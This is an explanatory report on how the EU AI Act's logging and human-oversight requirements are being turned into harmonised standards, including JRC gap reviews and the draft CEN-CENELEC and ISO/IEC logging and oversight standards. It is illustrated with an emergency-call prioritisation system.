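# Standards for human oversight and record keeping in AI: what they leave unspecified and how much technical detail assessors need

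## What EU law requires and how standards give it detail

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Among other things, it requires human oversight and record keeping for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be, or be a safety component of, a product that EU product law already requires an outside body to check (Annex I, which covers toys, lifts and medical devices, among others). Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of such uses. Duties are split between the provider, which develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

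For example, Annex III covers a system that proposes a priority for each emergency call to a call handler, who can change the priority. The company that built the software is therefore a provider with high-risk duties, and the ambulance or police service that runs the control room is a deployer.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation changed dates and procedures but did not change the four articles that matter most here (12, 14, 19 and 26). The account below follows the amended text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

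### What the Act requires of logs

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. This is a duty about capability, and it falls on the provider at the design stage. The system does not have to record everything. Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and the events that count are those relevant for:

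- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification (a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose);
- post-market monitoring, which is the provider's continuing review of experience with its systems once they are in use;
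- the deployer's own monitoring of the system in operation.

A provider still has to turn these purposes into a list of events to log. For the emergency-call system, most engineers would probably agree that the log should include the proposed priority and the time. Article 12 does not settle whether it should also include the software version, the system's confidence in its proposal, the audio of the call, or how long the handler looked at the screen before accepting, and engineers might well disagree about these.

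The exception is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. For these systems, Article 12 requires the logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the emergency service hosts the software on its own servers, the logs are probably under its control alone. If the provider hosts it, both may have the duty. Under Article 21, a competent authority can obtain access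 to logs the provider controls by making a reasoned request. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs.

### What the Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

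The core of the article is a list of what the system must enable the designated person, the one who has the job of oversight, to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
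- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state through a "stop" button or similar procedure.

All five carry the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate", and some are much easier to check than others. An assessor can sit at a call handler's desk and see whether the screen allows a change of priority. It is harder to check whether the handler remains aware of automation bias late in a night shift, after several hundred sensible proposals in a row, because that awareness is a state of mind and Article 14 contains no measure of it.

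For remote biometric identification, the deployer may take no action on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the ground that it is disproportionate. The log must identify the people who verified the result, so an auditor can later establish that the check took place. The Act does not explicitly link oversight to logging for other high-risk uses. For example, no article expressly requires an emergency-call log to show that a handler changed a call's priority, or who changed it.

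Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. The Act sets no hours of training, staffing ratio or level of seniority, and Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Except in critical infrastructure, Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first use and to describe in the assessment how they will implement oversight.

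### How a legal duty reaches an assessor

The AI Act uses the EU's long-established method for turning general product law into something an engineer can test. Legislators set the essential requirements, and standards bodies write the technical detail at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the resulting harmonised standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications.

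1. The Commission issues a standardisation request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations responsible for this work, for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one, in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026.

2. A committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC do this through Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in June 2021. Its working groups draft, comment and revise. The Commission sees a draft before it goes out for enquiry, as the trade union confederation ETUC reported in the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

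3. The draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies in 34 countries can vote and send comments. Interested parties comment through their national body, as a JTC 21 presentation to the Council of the European Union explains. For the quality management standard, prEN 18286, countries had twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

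4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission assesses it. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Publication by the standards bodies alone has no special legal effect under the Act.

5. Citation in the Official Journal brings the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to the standard meets the corresponding requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. An annex to each harmonised standard, Annex ZA, sets out which requirements it aims to cover.

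6. Someone carries out the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the requirements. The provider then draws up a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

Step 3 is now a weaker filter. A second ballot, the formal vote, normally follows the enquiry, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided, as an exceptional measure to save time, that a draft with a positive enquiry result may skip it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee then deals with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it starts work on right after publication. If a national body finds the logging clauses too vague but fails to block the draft, the vague text may therefore be published first and fixed later.

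The quality management draft was blocked at its enquiry because too few countries voted for it and they represented too small a share of the population. ETUC reported that the draft drew 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and CEN and CENELEC published it in October 2026.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can comply by other means, but Article 17 requires it to document them, and it must then show compliance without the presumption of conformity. If standards fail to arrive, the Commission can write common specifications under Article 41, which carry the same presumption. A missed deadline is one of the conditions that can allow this, but the Commission must also conclude that no reference to a suitable standard will appear in the Official Journal "within a reasonable period", which leaves it plenty of room for judgement.

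### Who carries out the assessment

Readers who know medical devices or pressure vessels may expect an independent laboratory at step 6. For most of Annex III there is none. The alternative to self-assessment is a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law. Article 43 divides the field like this:

| High-risk system | Main duties apply from | Who assesses |
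|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (hiring, credit scoring, emergency calls and others) | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition) | 2 December 2027 | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
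| Products under Annex I, Section A (medical devices, lifts, toys and others) | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the product's own legislation requires |

For biometric systems, standards determine who checks compliance. A provider must go to a notified body if it applies only part of a harmonised standard, or if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist. If law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

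A similar rule applies under some product laws, which let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendment, a system that falls under both Annex III and a Section A product law follows the product law's procedure. For example, an emergency-call system that also qualified as a medical device would follow the medical device procedure, which may involve a notified body.

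Ordinarily, though, the emergency-call provider assesses itself, whether or not a standard exists. Its own staff examine the quality management system and the technical documentation and conclude that the logging and oversight are adequate. The first outsider to test that conclusion may be a market surveillance authority, perhaps after something has gone wrong. The Commission can change this by delegated act and require notified bodies to assess other Annex III uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

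This makes the wording of the standards more important. A notified body can learn to interpret a vague phrase consistently because it sees many products, while hundreds of providers each assessing their own product lack that shared experience.

### "Shall" and "should", process and product

In European and international standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A provider must meet every applicable "shall" to claim conformity, but can ignore a "should". EU legislation has a comparable convention, which the 2026 amendment illustrates. Its recital 21, which explains the law but is not binding, states that the Commission "should request" standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. The corresponding addition to Article 40 uses "shall request", which obliges the Commission to do so.

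Some documents contain no requirements. The international draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance, so an assessor can draw ideas from it but cannot fail anyone for not following it. JTC 21 is preparing a technical report to explain how its standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, that report contains neither guidance nor requirements and gives no presumption of conformity.

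A requirement that uses "shall" can still be imprecise. For example, two assessors could read "The provider shall log appropriate events" in opposite ways.

Separately from that distinction, requirements can apply to a process or to a product. A process requirement governs what an organisation does. For example, it may say that the organisation shall have a procedure for deciding which events to log and shall review the decision every year. A product requirement governs the system itself, for example by saying that it shall record the proposed priority, the final priority and the time of any change. A process requirement can be precise about meetings and documents and still leave open what the log must contain. Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, is a process requirement, and EN 18286 is the standard for it. Articles 12 and 14 are mainly product requirements, since they concern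 what a system can record and what it lets a person do.

The draft logging standard seems to combine product and process requirements. Its free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes the contents page, introduction and scope but not the main clauses. The contents page has headings for events to log, which sound like product requirements, next to one on "continual reassessment of events to log", which sounds like a process requirement. According to the introduction, the standard contains "requirements for how to determine exactly which events are logged". If that description is accurate, two providers could follow the same steps correctly and end up with different logs.

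### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the standards were late.

The Act applies to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this to later units of the same type and model, so a supplier may keep selling an unchanged design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A control room that buys its call-priority software in early 2027 could therefore run it until August 2030 without the logging and oversight duties, provided nobody significantly changes the design.

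The amendment also allows particular duties, including those on logs and oversight, to be limited where a product law in Section A already protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying these cases by 2 August 2027. Machinery is no longer in Section A. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

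### Where the drafts stand

In early 2026 JTC 21 still planned one document for all three subjects. ETUC's February newsletter lists the draft European standard (prEN) 18229-1 as "Logging, transparency and human oversight" and says the working group's final version had already been submitted to the Commission. The committee then split it, apparently in two stages. On 11 March the Serbian standards institute (ISS) registered a Part 3 covering both transparency and human oversight (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). By the summer there were three separate parts.

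Part 1, on logging, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). If the enquiry lasted the usual twelve weeks, voting closed around 20 August.

Part 2 now covers transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope but no enquiry date. Part 2 used to be a different standard, on accuracy and robustness, so older material may use the number for that one. An earlier project page in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists Part 2 under the old title.

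The draft of Part 3, on human oversight, was published in Germany on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, sells this draft from €105.20 and the draft on logging from €90.50.

None of the three was a finished standard by late October. According to the European Parliament's briefing of 21 October, one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published and the rest were still in development. Providers therefore cannot yet rely on a harmonised standard for a presumption of conformity covering their logging or oversight arrangements.

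The logging standard also depends on other standards. Its free sample cites EN 18286 on quality management, prEN 18228 on risk management and ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging as normative references, which means that some or all of their content counts as part of its own requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard that CEN and CENELEC are adopting in parallel. It was at the enquiry stage until 10 February 2026, and ETUC expected it to support Article 12 "at least in part", if the Commission's assessment is positive. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry now lists it as a final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, alongside a European final draft. The international text therefore appears complete or nearly complete, but European adoption is still to come. The most recent news on ISO/IEC 42105, the guidance on human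 oversight, is older and concerns a final ballot that ran until 19 February 2026.

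## What the reviews of existing standards found missing

Between 2021 and 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, published three reports comparing AI standards with the requirements of the AI Act, then still a proposal. The JRC wrote them to help the standards bodies decide what they could adopt and what they would have to write themselves. It found too little in existing standards on both human oversight and record keeping. The draft European standards have since addressed much of what the JRC found missing, so the reports are now mostly of historical interest, but they give a baseline for judging those drafts.

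### The 2021 survey

Nativi and De Nigris (2021), in *AI Watch*, surveyed about 140 standards, technical reports and sets of certification criteria. The documents came from ISO and IEC (the main international standards bodies), ETSI (which writes European telecommunications standards), the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, and the IEEE (an association of engineers that also publishes standards). They broke the proposed Act into eight requirements, including record keeping and human oversight, and mapped the documents to these requirements.

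Nativi and De Nigris closely read only the parts of this collection that came from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and ETSI's group on AI security. They did not have the full IEEE texts and relied on abstracts and metadata. They also left out biometrics, although remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act specifies what a log must contain.

The survey's preliminary list of gaps later grew, partly because the test for a gap became stricter. A JTC 21 advisory group planning the European work excluded both documents without requirements, such as technical reports, and drafts that might not mature before the Act came into force. The JRC did the same in its next review. From then on, a subject counted as a gap if no mature standard set requirements on it, even if several documents discussed it.

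### How the 2023 review scored documents

In January 2023 the JRC turned to the IEEE texts that the survey had not covered in depth. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed eight documents: five standards, some still in draft, and three certification suites, which list criteria and evidence for assessors. The method had four steps:

1. Two experts read each document independently and filled in a common questionnaire. It covered how broadly the document applied to AI and across sectors, how mature and detailed it was, how easily a provider could show compliance or an assessor could test it, what it lacked, and how it fitted with other standards.
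2. The same experts went through the relevant articles of the proposed Act paragraph by paragraph and noted which clauses of the document addressed them.
3. The two met, compared their views and agreed on a single review, with a score of up to 1 for each article that the document covered to a meaningful extent.
4. Different experts then compared the most relevant standards with ISO/IEC's work on the same subjects.

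The score approximates a product:

score ≈ breadth of coverage × depth of coverage

Breadth is how much of the article the document covers, and depth is how much technical detail it gives. A score of 1 means the document covers the whole article at the best level of detail. A score above 0 means at least some clauses would help a provider.

Each score is the share of an article that a document covers multiplied by the depth of its coverage, which makes the scores look low. For example, a document that covered half of an article at three quarters of the ideal depth would score 0.375, or 0.38 after rounding. One that covered three quarters of the article at half the ideal depth would get the same score, though a provider would probably use the two documents quite differently. Many of the IEEE documents predated the proposed Act, so the reviewers regarded any substantial match as very positive.

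### What the IEEE transparency standard covered

The most useful document for both human oversight and record keeping was P7001, a draft IEEE standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The reviewers used the October 2021 version. The standard is based on the principle that people should always be able to find out why and how a system made a particular decision.

*IEEE P7001*, a paper about the draft standard P7001, describes how the drafters made transparency testable, which is difficult because transparency is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. An accident investigator may be unable to discover anything about what led up to an accident, or may be able to build a detailed timeline, and a standard can set thresholds between those extremes. P7001 therefore has a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5 (the maximum achievable) for each of five audiences. Each level from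 1 to 5 is a separate requirement, which makes 25 requirements in all.

IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists users, people who validate or certify systems, investigators and expert advisers among the audiences. Each audience has its own scale, so a system can be at different levels for different people. The emergency-call software might give call handlers little more than a good manual but let an investigator reconstruct every proposal it made.

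For users, the first two levels involve documentation, example scenarios, principles of operation and interactive training material. Some of this material must let expert users rehearse their interactions with the system. At the higher levels the system has to explain its decisions, and at the most demanding levels it has to do so by sophisticated means such as natural language.

Soler Garrido and colleagues scored the draft on three articles:

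| Requirement in the proposed Act | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Record keeping (Article 12) | 0.75 | Covers standard formats, timestamped data, inputs, outputs and decisions; supports the investigation of incidents |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | 0.38 | Detailed on information, training and explanations; limited on control and intervention |
| Transparency and information to users (Article 13) | 0.22 | Covers only some of the items that instructions for use must contain |

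The 0.75 is the highest score in the review, and P7001 was the only one of the five standards to receive any score for record keeping. This seems to be because P7001 is written partly for investigators, who need a record of what a system did to work out why it did it, so the standard has to cover logs. The reviewers found this material for expert audiences the most relevant to the Act's logging duties.

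On oversight, P7001 mainly covers what people can know about a system, while Article 14 also covers what they can do about it. Information and training help a call handler understand the system's limits and monitor it. But a handler who fully understands why the system proposed a low priority still needs a way to raise the priority, and P7001 had much less on this. One of the certification suites scored higher on oversight, at 0.56. Among the other standards, only a draft on algorithmic bias received an oversight score (0.19), partly because it covered complacency among the people supervising a system.

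P7001, a transparency standard, scored lowest on transparency because it is mostly about explaining how a system behaves, whereas Article 13 is largely about the contents of the instructions for use. P7001 did cover some of the same topics, such as the intended purpose and the training data.

The reviewers called the levels well defined and testable, but said that "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" needed more precise definitions if assessors were to apply them uniformly. They also doubted that anyone could assess the highest levels systematically. Numbered levels put the requirements in order, but assessors must still use judgement within each level. If a level called for a "detailed" record of a decision, one assessor might accept the proposed priority and the time, while another might want everything the system had taken from the call.

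### The two gaps

Apart from the material in P7001, Soler Garrido and colleagues found no AI-specific guidance on comprehensively recording a system's decisions, intermediate states and internal events. They accepted that other standards might already cover concerns common to most software, such as log formats.

In the emergency-call system, the decision is the proposed priority. An intermediate state could be the transcript the software makes of the call before it works out a priority, and an internal event could be the loading of a new model version. If the software transcribed "not breathing" as "now breathing", a log containing only the decision would show that the priority was too low, but assessors would need the transcript to see why.

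BSI, the British standards body, posted a proposal for a new standard, *AI system logging*, for comment. The proposal drew on the Act's text of November 2022. Its proposer had consulted AI auditors and an organisation that hoped to become a notified body, who reported technical problems in tracing machine learning models and difficulty in explaining what metrics meant. The proposer wanted requirements for record keeping and a common machine-readable log format. This supports the JRC's finding, although the evidence comes from one expert's consultation, not a survey.

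The standards had two gaps in human oversight. First, neither P7001 nor the ISO/IEC work on explanations meaningfully covered controllability, a person's ability to intervene in a system's operation. The reviewers said ISO/IEC TS 8200, a controllability specification then in development, might cover it. Second, the standards did not specify mature, tested methods of helping users interpret outputs. The reviewers added that these methods could be simple and did not have to involve explanations.

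### Why the JRC was cautious about explanations

Explainable AI is the research field that tries to show why a model produced a particular output. The reviewers agreed, with reservations, that it could help an overseer. They wrote that a trustworthy explanation may be one of the most effective ways to ensure that a person can decide when to disregard or reverse an output.

Their doubt was whether the available explanations were trustworthy. They listed four known problems:

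- An explanation may not reflect how the system actually reached its decision. For example, it might highlight the caller's word "dizzy" when background noise had in fact lowered the priority.
- The same method may give different explanations of the same case on different runs.
- Users may not understand the explanation.
- Explanations can make automation bias worse.

The ISO/IEC draft on explanation methods, TS 6254, acknowledged the first problem as an open research question for a number of methods. The reviewers complained that the draft then catalogued methods without comparing their maturity or discussing their known limitations. P7001, by contrast, set out what explanations should achieve but not how to produce them. The two documents could complement each other, but a provider who used both might still produce an explanation that misled the call handler.

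This mattered for the European standards because the Commission had requested consolidated and robust methods. The reviewers concluded that few explanation methods were ready, and that the highest levels of P7001 went beyond the Act's requirements. In their reading, Articles 13 and 14 require users to be able to interpret outputs but do not require every high-risk system to be explainable. Documentation, a suitable interface or a well-calibrated confidence measure could also help users interpret outputs. A confidence measure is well calibrated when stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that about 90% of a large set of proposals given 90% confidence are right.

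The reviewers were more positive about explanation methods for developers and other experts, who can learn the methods' limits and use the methods to debug a model or test its robustness. They also warned that work on explanations should not lead standards bodies to neglect other parts of oversight, such as controllability. Their view that few methods were mature applies to early 2023 and may become outdated, but Articles 13 and 14 leave the choice of method open regardless of the state of research.

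### How much weight the scores can bear

The scores are expert judgements, and Soler Garrido and colleagues advise readers not to rely on them alone. The experts were all JRC staff who also wrote the review. Two of them assessed each document independently, which should have caught some individual errors, but the review gives only the consensus. The rate at which the two disagreed would have been useful evidence on whether trained assessors with the same questionnaire can agree.

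The scale also seems coarse. Of the 36 scores in the review, 31 match the result of rating breadth and depth in steps of 0.25 and multiplying the two ratings. The reviewers do not describe such a procedure, so this is an inference. If it is right, the gap between 0.38 and 0.56 could come from a single step on one of the two ratings, and small differences between documents mean little. The difference between P7001's 0.75 on logs and 0.38 on oversight is larger, and the reviewers' comments explain it. The reviewers did not score articles that a document covered only slightly, so a missing score does not mean zero.

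The comparison used drafts of both texts. IEEE (2022) published the final transparency standard on 4 March 2022, ten months before the review of its October 2021 draft appeared, so the scores may not apply to the final text. The AI Act was still under negotiation, but this probably affected the comparison less on human oversight and record keeping than on other subjects. The November 2022 text that BSI reproduces already has the three logging purposes and the list of biometric records that are in the final Article 12. The proposed Article 14 that the reviewers quote already includes the overseer's ability to disregard, override or reverse an output.

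A more serious limit is that the JRC's reports covered only standards dealing with AI or autonomous systems. Standards for other safety-critical equipment may contain solutions to parts of the same problem without mentioning AI. The reviewers themselves wrote of an "apparent lack" in the documents examined so far. Their findings are good evidence that AI standards contained little on these subjects in early 2023, but much weaker evidence that nobody had worked out how to record or interrupt an automated process.

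### What the later drafts took up

The third report, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, May 2023), examined JTC 21's own plans. It found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. Progress was then slower than expected. In a 2024 brief that also set out what good standards should look like, the Joint Research Centre attributed the delays partly to the difficulty of agreeing on new projects and their scope.

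Two documents now address the logging gap. The first is ISO/IEC 24970, which, according to DIN, provides requirements for logging events in AI systems. In Europe, the JTC 21 working group that had discussed the BSI proposal is responsible for it. The second is Part 1 of the European trustworthiness framework. The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's draft defines an event as a change of state "of any type" or a change in circumstances, which is broad enough to include intermediate states and internal events. But the sample's wording is that events "can include" changes in the state of the AI system, and in standards "can" expresses a possibility, so the definition alone would not oblige the emergency-call provider to log the transcript.

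For oversight, the contents page of CEN-CENELEC's Part 3 has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving the system to a safe state. These closely match the missing material on control. Other headings cover support for designated persons in interpreting outputs, and their training material. The headings show that the committee addressed both parts of the gap, but they don't show whether it followed the JRC's advice to prefer simple, proven methods. Information to users, on which P7001 scored lowest, now falls under Part 2.

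A newer ISO/IEC draft, 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, extends the controllability specification that the JRC pointed to in 2023. Because it is guidance, it would not close the gap under the stricter test that the JRC used in its IEEE review.

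## Which events an AI system should log

Outside remote biometric identification, the AI Act leaves providers to work out which events to log. The Commission's request to the standards bodies adds no detail. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the request's only requirement for logging is that the standards shall "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 12, which is the article that needed more detail. The draft standards go further, but they rely heavily on the provider's own risk analysis.

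### What counts as an event

CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, defines an event broadly as a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that an expected change that does not occur is also an event. So it is an event when a call handler neither accepts nor changes a proposed priority within a minute, or when a transcript never arrives. Engineers could easily leave these events out of the log, because no code runs when an expected change fails to occur.

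The draft's examples of events include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, computing resource use, security status and data quality. These would suit a factory or a heating system, but they don't include a person's decision or an individual output such as a proposed priority, although both fit the definition. An engineer who used the examples as a checklist would log the system's condition but not how it affected callers. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a December 2025 summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes an earlier version that distinguished changes inside the system from changes in external factors such as users or the environment. The clause on events in the May 2026 text no longer makes this distinction, though it may survive elsewhere in the draft.

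The same clause says that logs record events "according to pre-defined criteria", so the provider has to choose the criteria before it knows what will go wrong.

### How the European draft narrows the choice

The draft first requires the system to be capable of logging for the purposes in Article 12. The provider then determines how much traceability the system needs. A note defines traceability, for Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a modest target, because a log could show that the approved version was running on real emergency calls without showing why one caller got a low priority.

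The level of traceability depends on hazardous situations, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. For example, speech recognition that fails on a bad line is a hazard, and a caller with chest pain on a bad line is in a hazardous situation. The provider's answers to a table of questions about these situations determine which extra requirements apply. The free sample of the draft ends in the first row, which concerns whether the harm associated with "any identified hazardous situation" is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. This would apply to a death after a delayed ambulance, but only if the provider had identified the situation that led to it.

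The draft then groups events by purpose. CEN-CENELEC's contents page lists five groups and a table summarising the events to log. The left column below gives the group headings in shortened form, and the right column gives examples for the emergency-call system, which are not from the draft.

| Purpose of the events | What the provider might log |
|---|---|
| Analysing hazardous situations relevant to an AI system "presenting a risk" (a legal term for risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable) | A low proposed priority on a call with poor audio |
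| Analysing other hazardous situations that can threaten health, safety or fundamental rights | A call in a language the system does not support |
| Detecting potential substantial modifications | The loading of a new model, or a change to the priority scale |
| Post-market monitoring | Every proposal and final priority, to show how often handlers disagree |
| Monitoring by the deployer | Outages, slow responses, a sudden rise in low-confidence proposals |

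The last two groups could be important because they do not have to start from a hazard. A provider that logs every proposal for post-market monitoring will also record the failures it did not anticipate. The headings do not show whether the draft requires providers to log every proposal.

Remote biometric identification has its own clause, with a subclause for each item that Article 12 requires in the log. The draft defines a period of use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. It also distinguishes checking one known person against a database from checking a stream of passers-by. The first might take seconds, while a camera at a station might run for weeks. In that case the start and end times give little information, and most of it has to come from the records of matches. Under Article 12 those records cover input data that led to a match, so if the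 system fails to recognise a wanted person, the Act's minimum log contains no trace of the failure. Closing this gap completely would mean keeping the face of everyone who walked past, which is a good reason not to do so.

### What ISO/IEC 24970 adds

The European draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour under the Vienna Agreement, a 1991 cooperation arrangement between ISO and CEN. The international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one adapts it to the AI Act. The details below come from the enquiry draft, which DIN published in Germany in December 2025, and the final draft may differ.

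The enquiry draft sorts the triggers for logging into three categories:

- **Operation:** software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests, the outcomes of those requests, and the transmission of user information.
- **Automated monitoring:** adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool the model), unwanted bias, inputs outside the domain the system was built for, and model drift, as well as logging during model development for audit purposes.
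- **Human oversight:** a single clause with no subdivisions. VDE's summary describes it as covering interventions by users or operators.

These fit the emergency-call system much better than the European draft's examples. An incoming call would probably count as a user request, the proposed priority as its outcome, and a handler's change to that priority as human oversight. A provider that recorded all three would have the core of a useful log.

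The information to record about each event seems weighted towards errors. According to VDE, it includes error codes, messages, severity, impact, system context, the failed operation, any retries and fallbacks, and who was notified, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. These details are valuable when the software detects a failure. But if it transcribes "not breathing" as "now breathing", no operation fails and there is no error code. The draft defines a software error as an erroneous result, which is broad enough to include the bad transcript, but an error can only set off a trigger if something detects it.

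The ISO/IEC draft's clause on design also states that relevant events "shall be selected based on risk", taking into account the most effective and efficient way to manage that risk.

### When the provider misses a risk

The risk analysis follows a separate draft, prEN 18228. This draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to identify hazards and set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify acceptable risk levels. It lists the logging draft (under its old title) among its normative references, so the two documents depend on each other. To find out what the emergency-call system must log, an assessor therefore goes from the Act to the logging standard, then to the risk standard, and finally to the provider's own risk file.

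Suppose that file covers bad lines, outages and callers who speak an unsupported language. The provider has set the system to log poor audio, lost connections, unrecognised languages and any proposal with confidence below 0.6, but has not considered that people having a stroke may slur their words, which the software turns into fluent but wrong sentences. A man having a stroke rings on a clear line, speaking a supported language, and the system proposes a low priority with a confidence of 0.91. This meets none of the logging conditions, so when his family complains, the log contains no record of the call.

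If the provider looks for new risks mainly in its logs, the missing record will also keep it from finding this one, so it will not add the risk to the file or start logging the event.

CEN-CENELEC's logging draft acknowledges that risks are "not necessarily identified by the provider" before the system goes on the market. The ISO/IEC text is narrower. It requires logging to be able to record events relevant to situations that can result in the system presenting a risk "according to the risk management process". Read literally, this wording leaves out risks the process missed.

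Several safeguards could help:

- *Reassessment.* The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, and the risk draft has clauses on collecting and reviewing information after sale. Complaints and ambulance crews' reports could reveal the stroke problem without any help from the log. But the new event would only appear in logs from then on. The calls that revealed the problem would still have no record, and nor would any similar calls that nobody complained about.
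- *Foreseeable misuse.* *AI Risk Management* extends the analysis beyond the intended purpose to misuse that can result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. This widens the search for hazards but does not help here, because the caller with the stroke is using the service exactly as intended.
- *Justification.* Under the ISO/IEC draft, the technical documentation must, as applicable, explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of them to log. An assessor can then challenge a bad criterion. It is harder to challenge one that is absent.

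*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of guiding questions for providers of hiring systems, includes the question of whether any system events are not logged automatically. The answer would give an assessor more information. If the emergency-call provider had to answer that its system does not automatically log "proposals with confidence above 0.6", a doctor or an experienced call handler would probably object straight away.

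#### Is the flexibility worth it?

There are decent reasons to let the provider choose which events to log. The European draft applies to every sector, and an event that matters in credit scoring may not exist in exam marking. Logging can also slow a system down and increase its footprint, according to the ISO/IEC draft. Recording everything also captures a lot of personal data, including medical details in emergency calls. The ISO/IEC draft's introduction adds that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and that what matters can change over time.

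If nobody can know in advance which events will matter, risk analysis alone seems insufficient for selecting them. The provider should then keep a basic record of every decision and use the risk analysis to decide what else to log.

The strength of the cost argument depends on the system. A basic record of an emergency-call decision might take up 500 bytes, so a million calls a year would produce half a gigabyte, which costs very little to store. The audio is much larger, but control rooms usually record calls anyway, so the log only needs a reference to the recording. The cost argument is much stronger for a system that reads a sensor a thousand times a second. The privacy argument is also weaker against a short record than against a full copy of the inputs.

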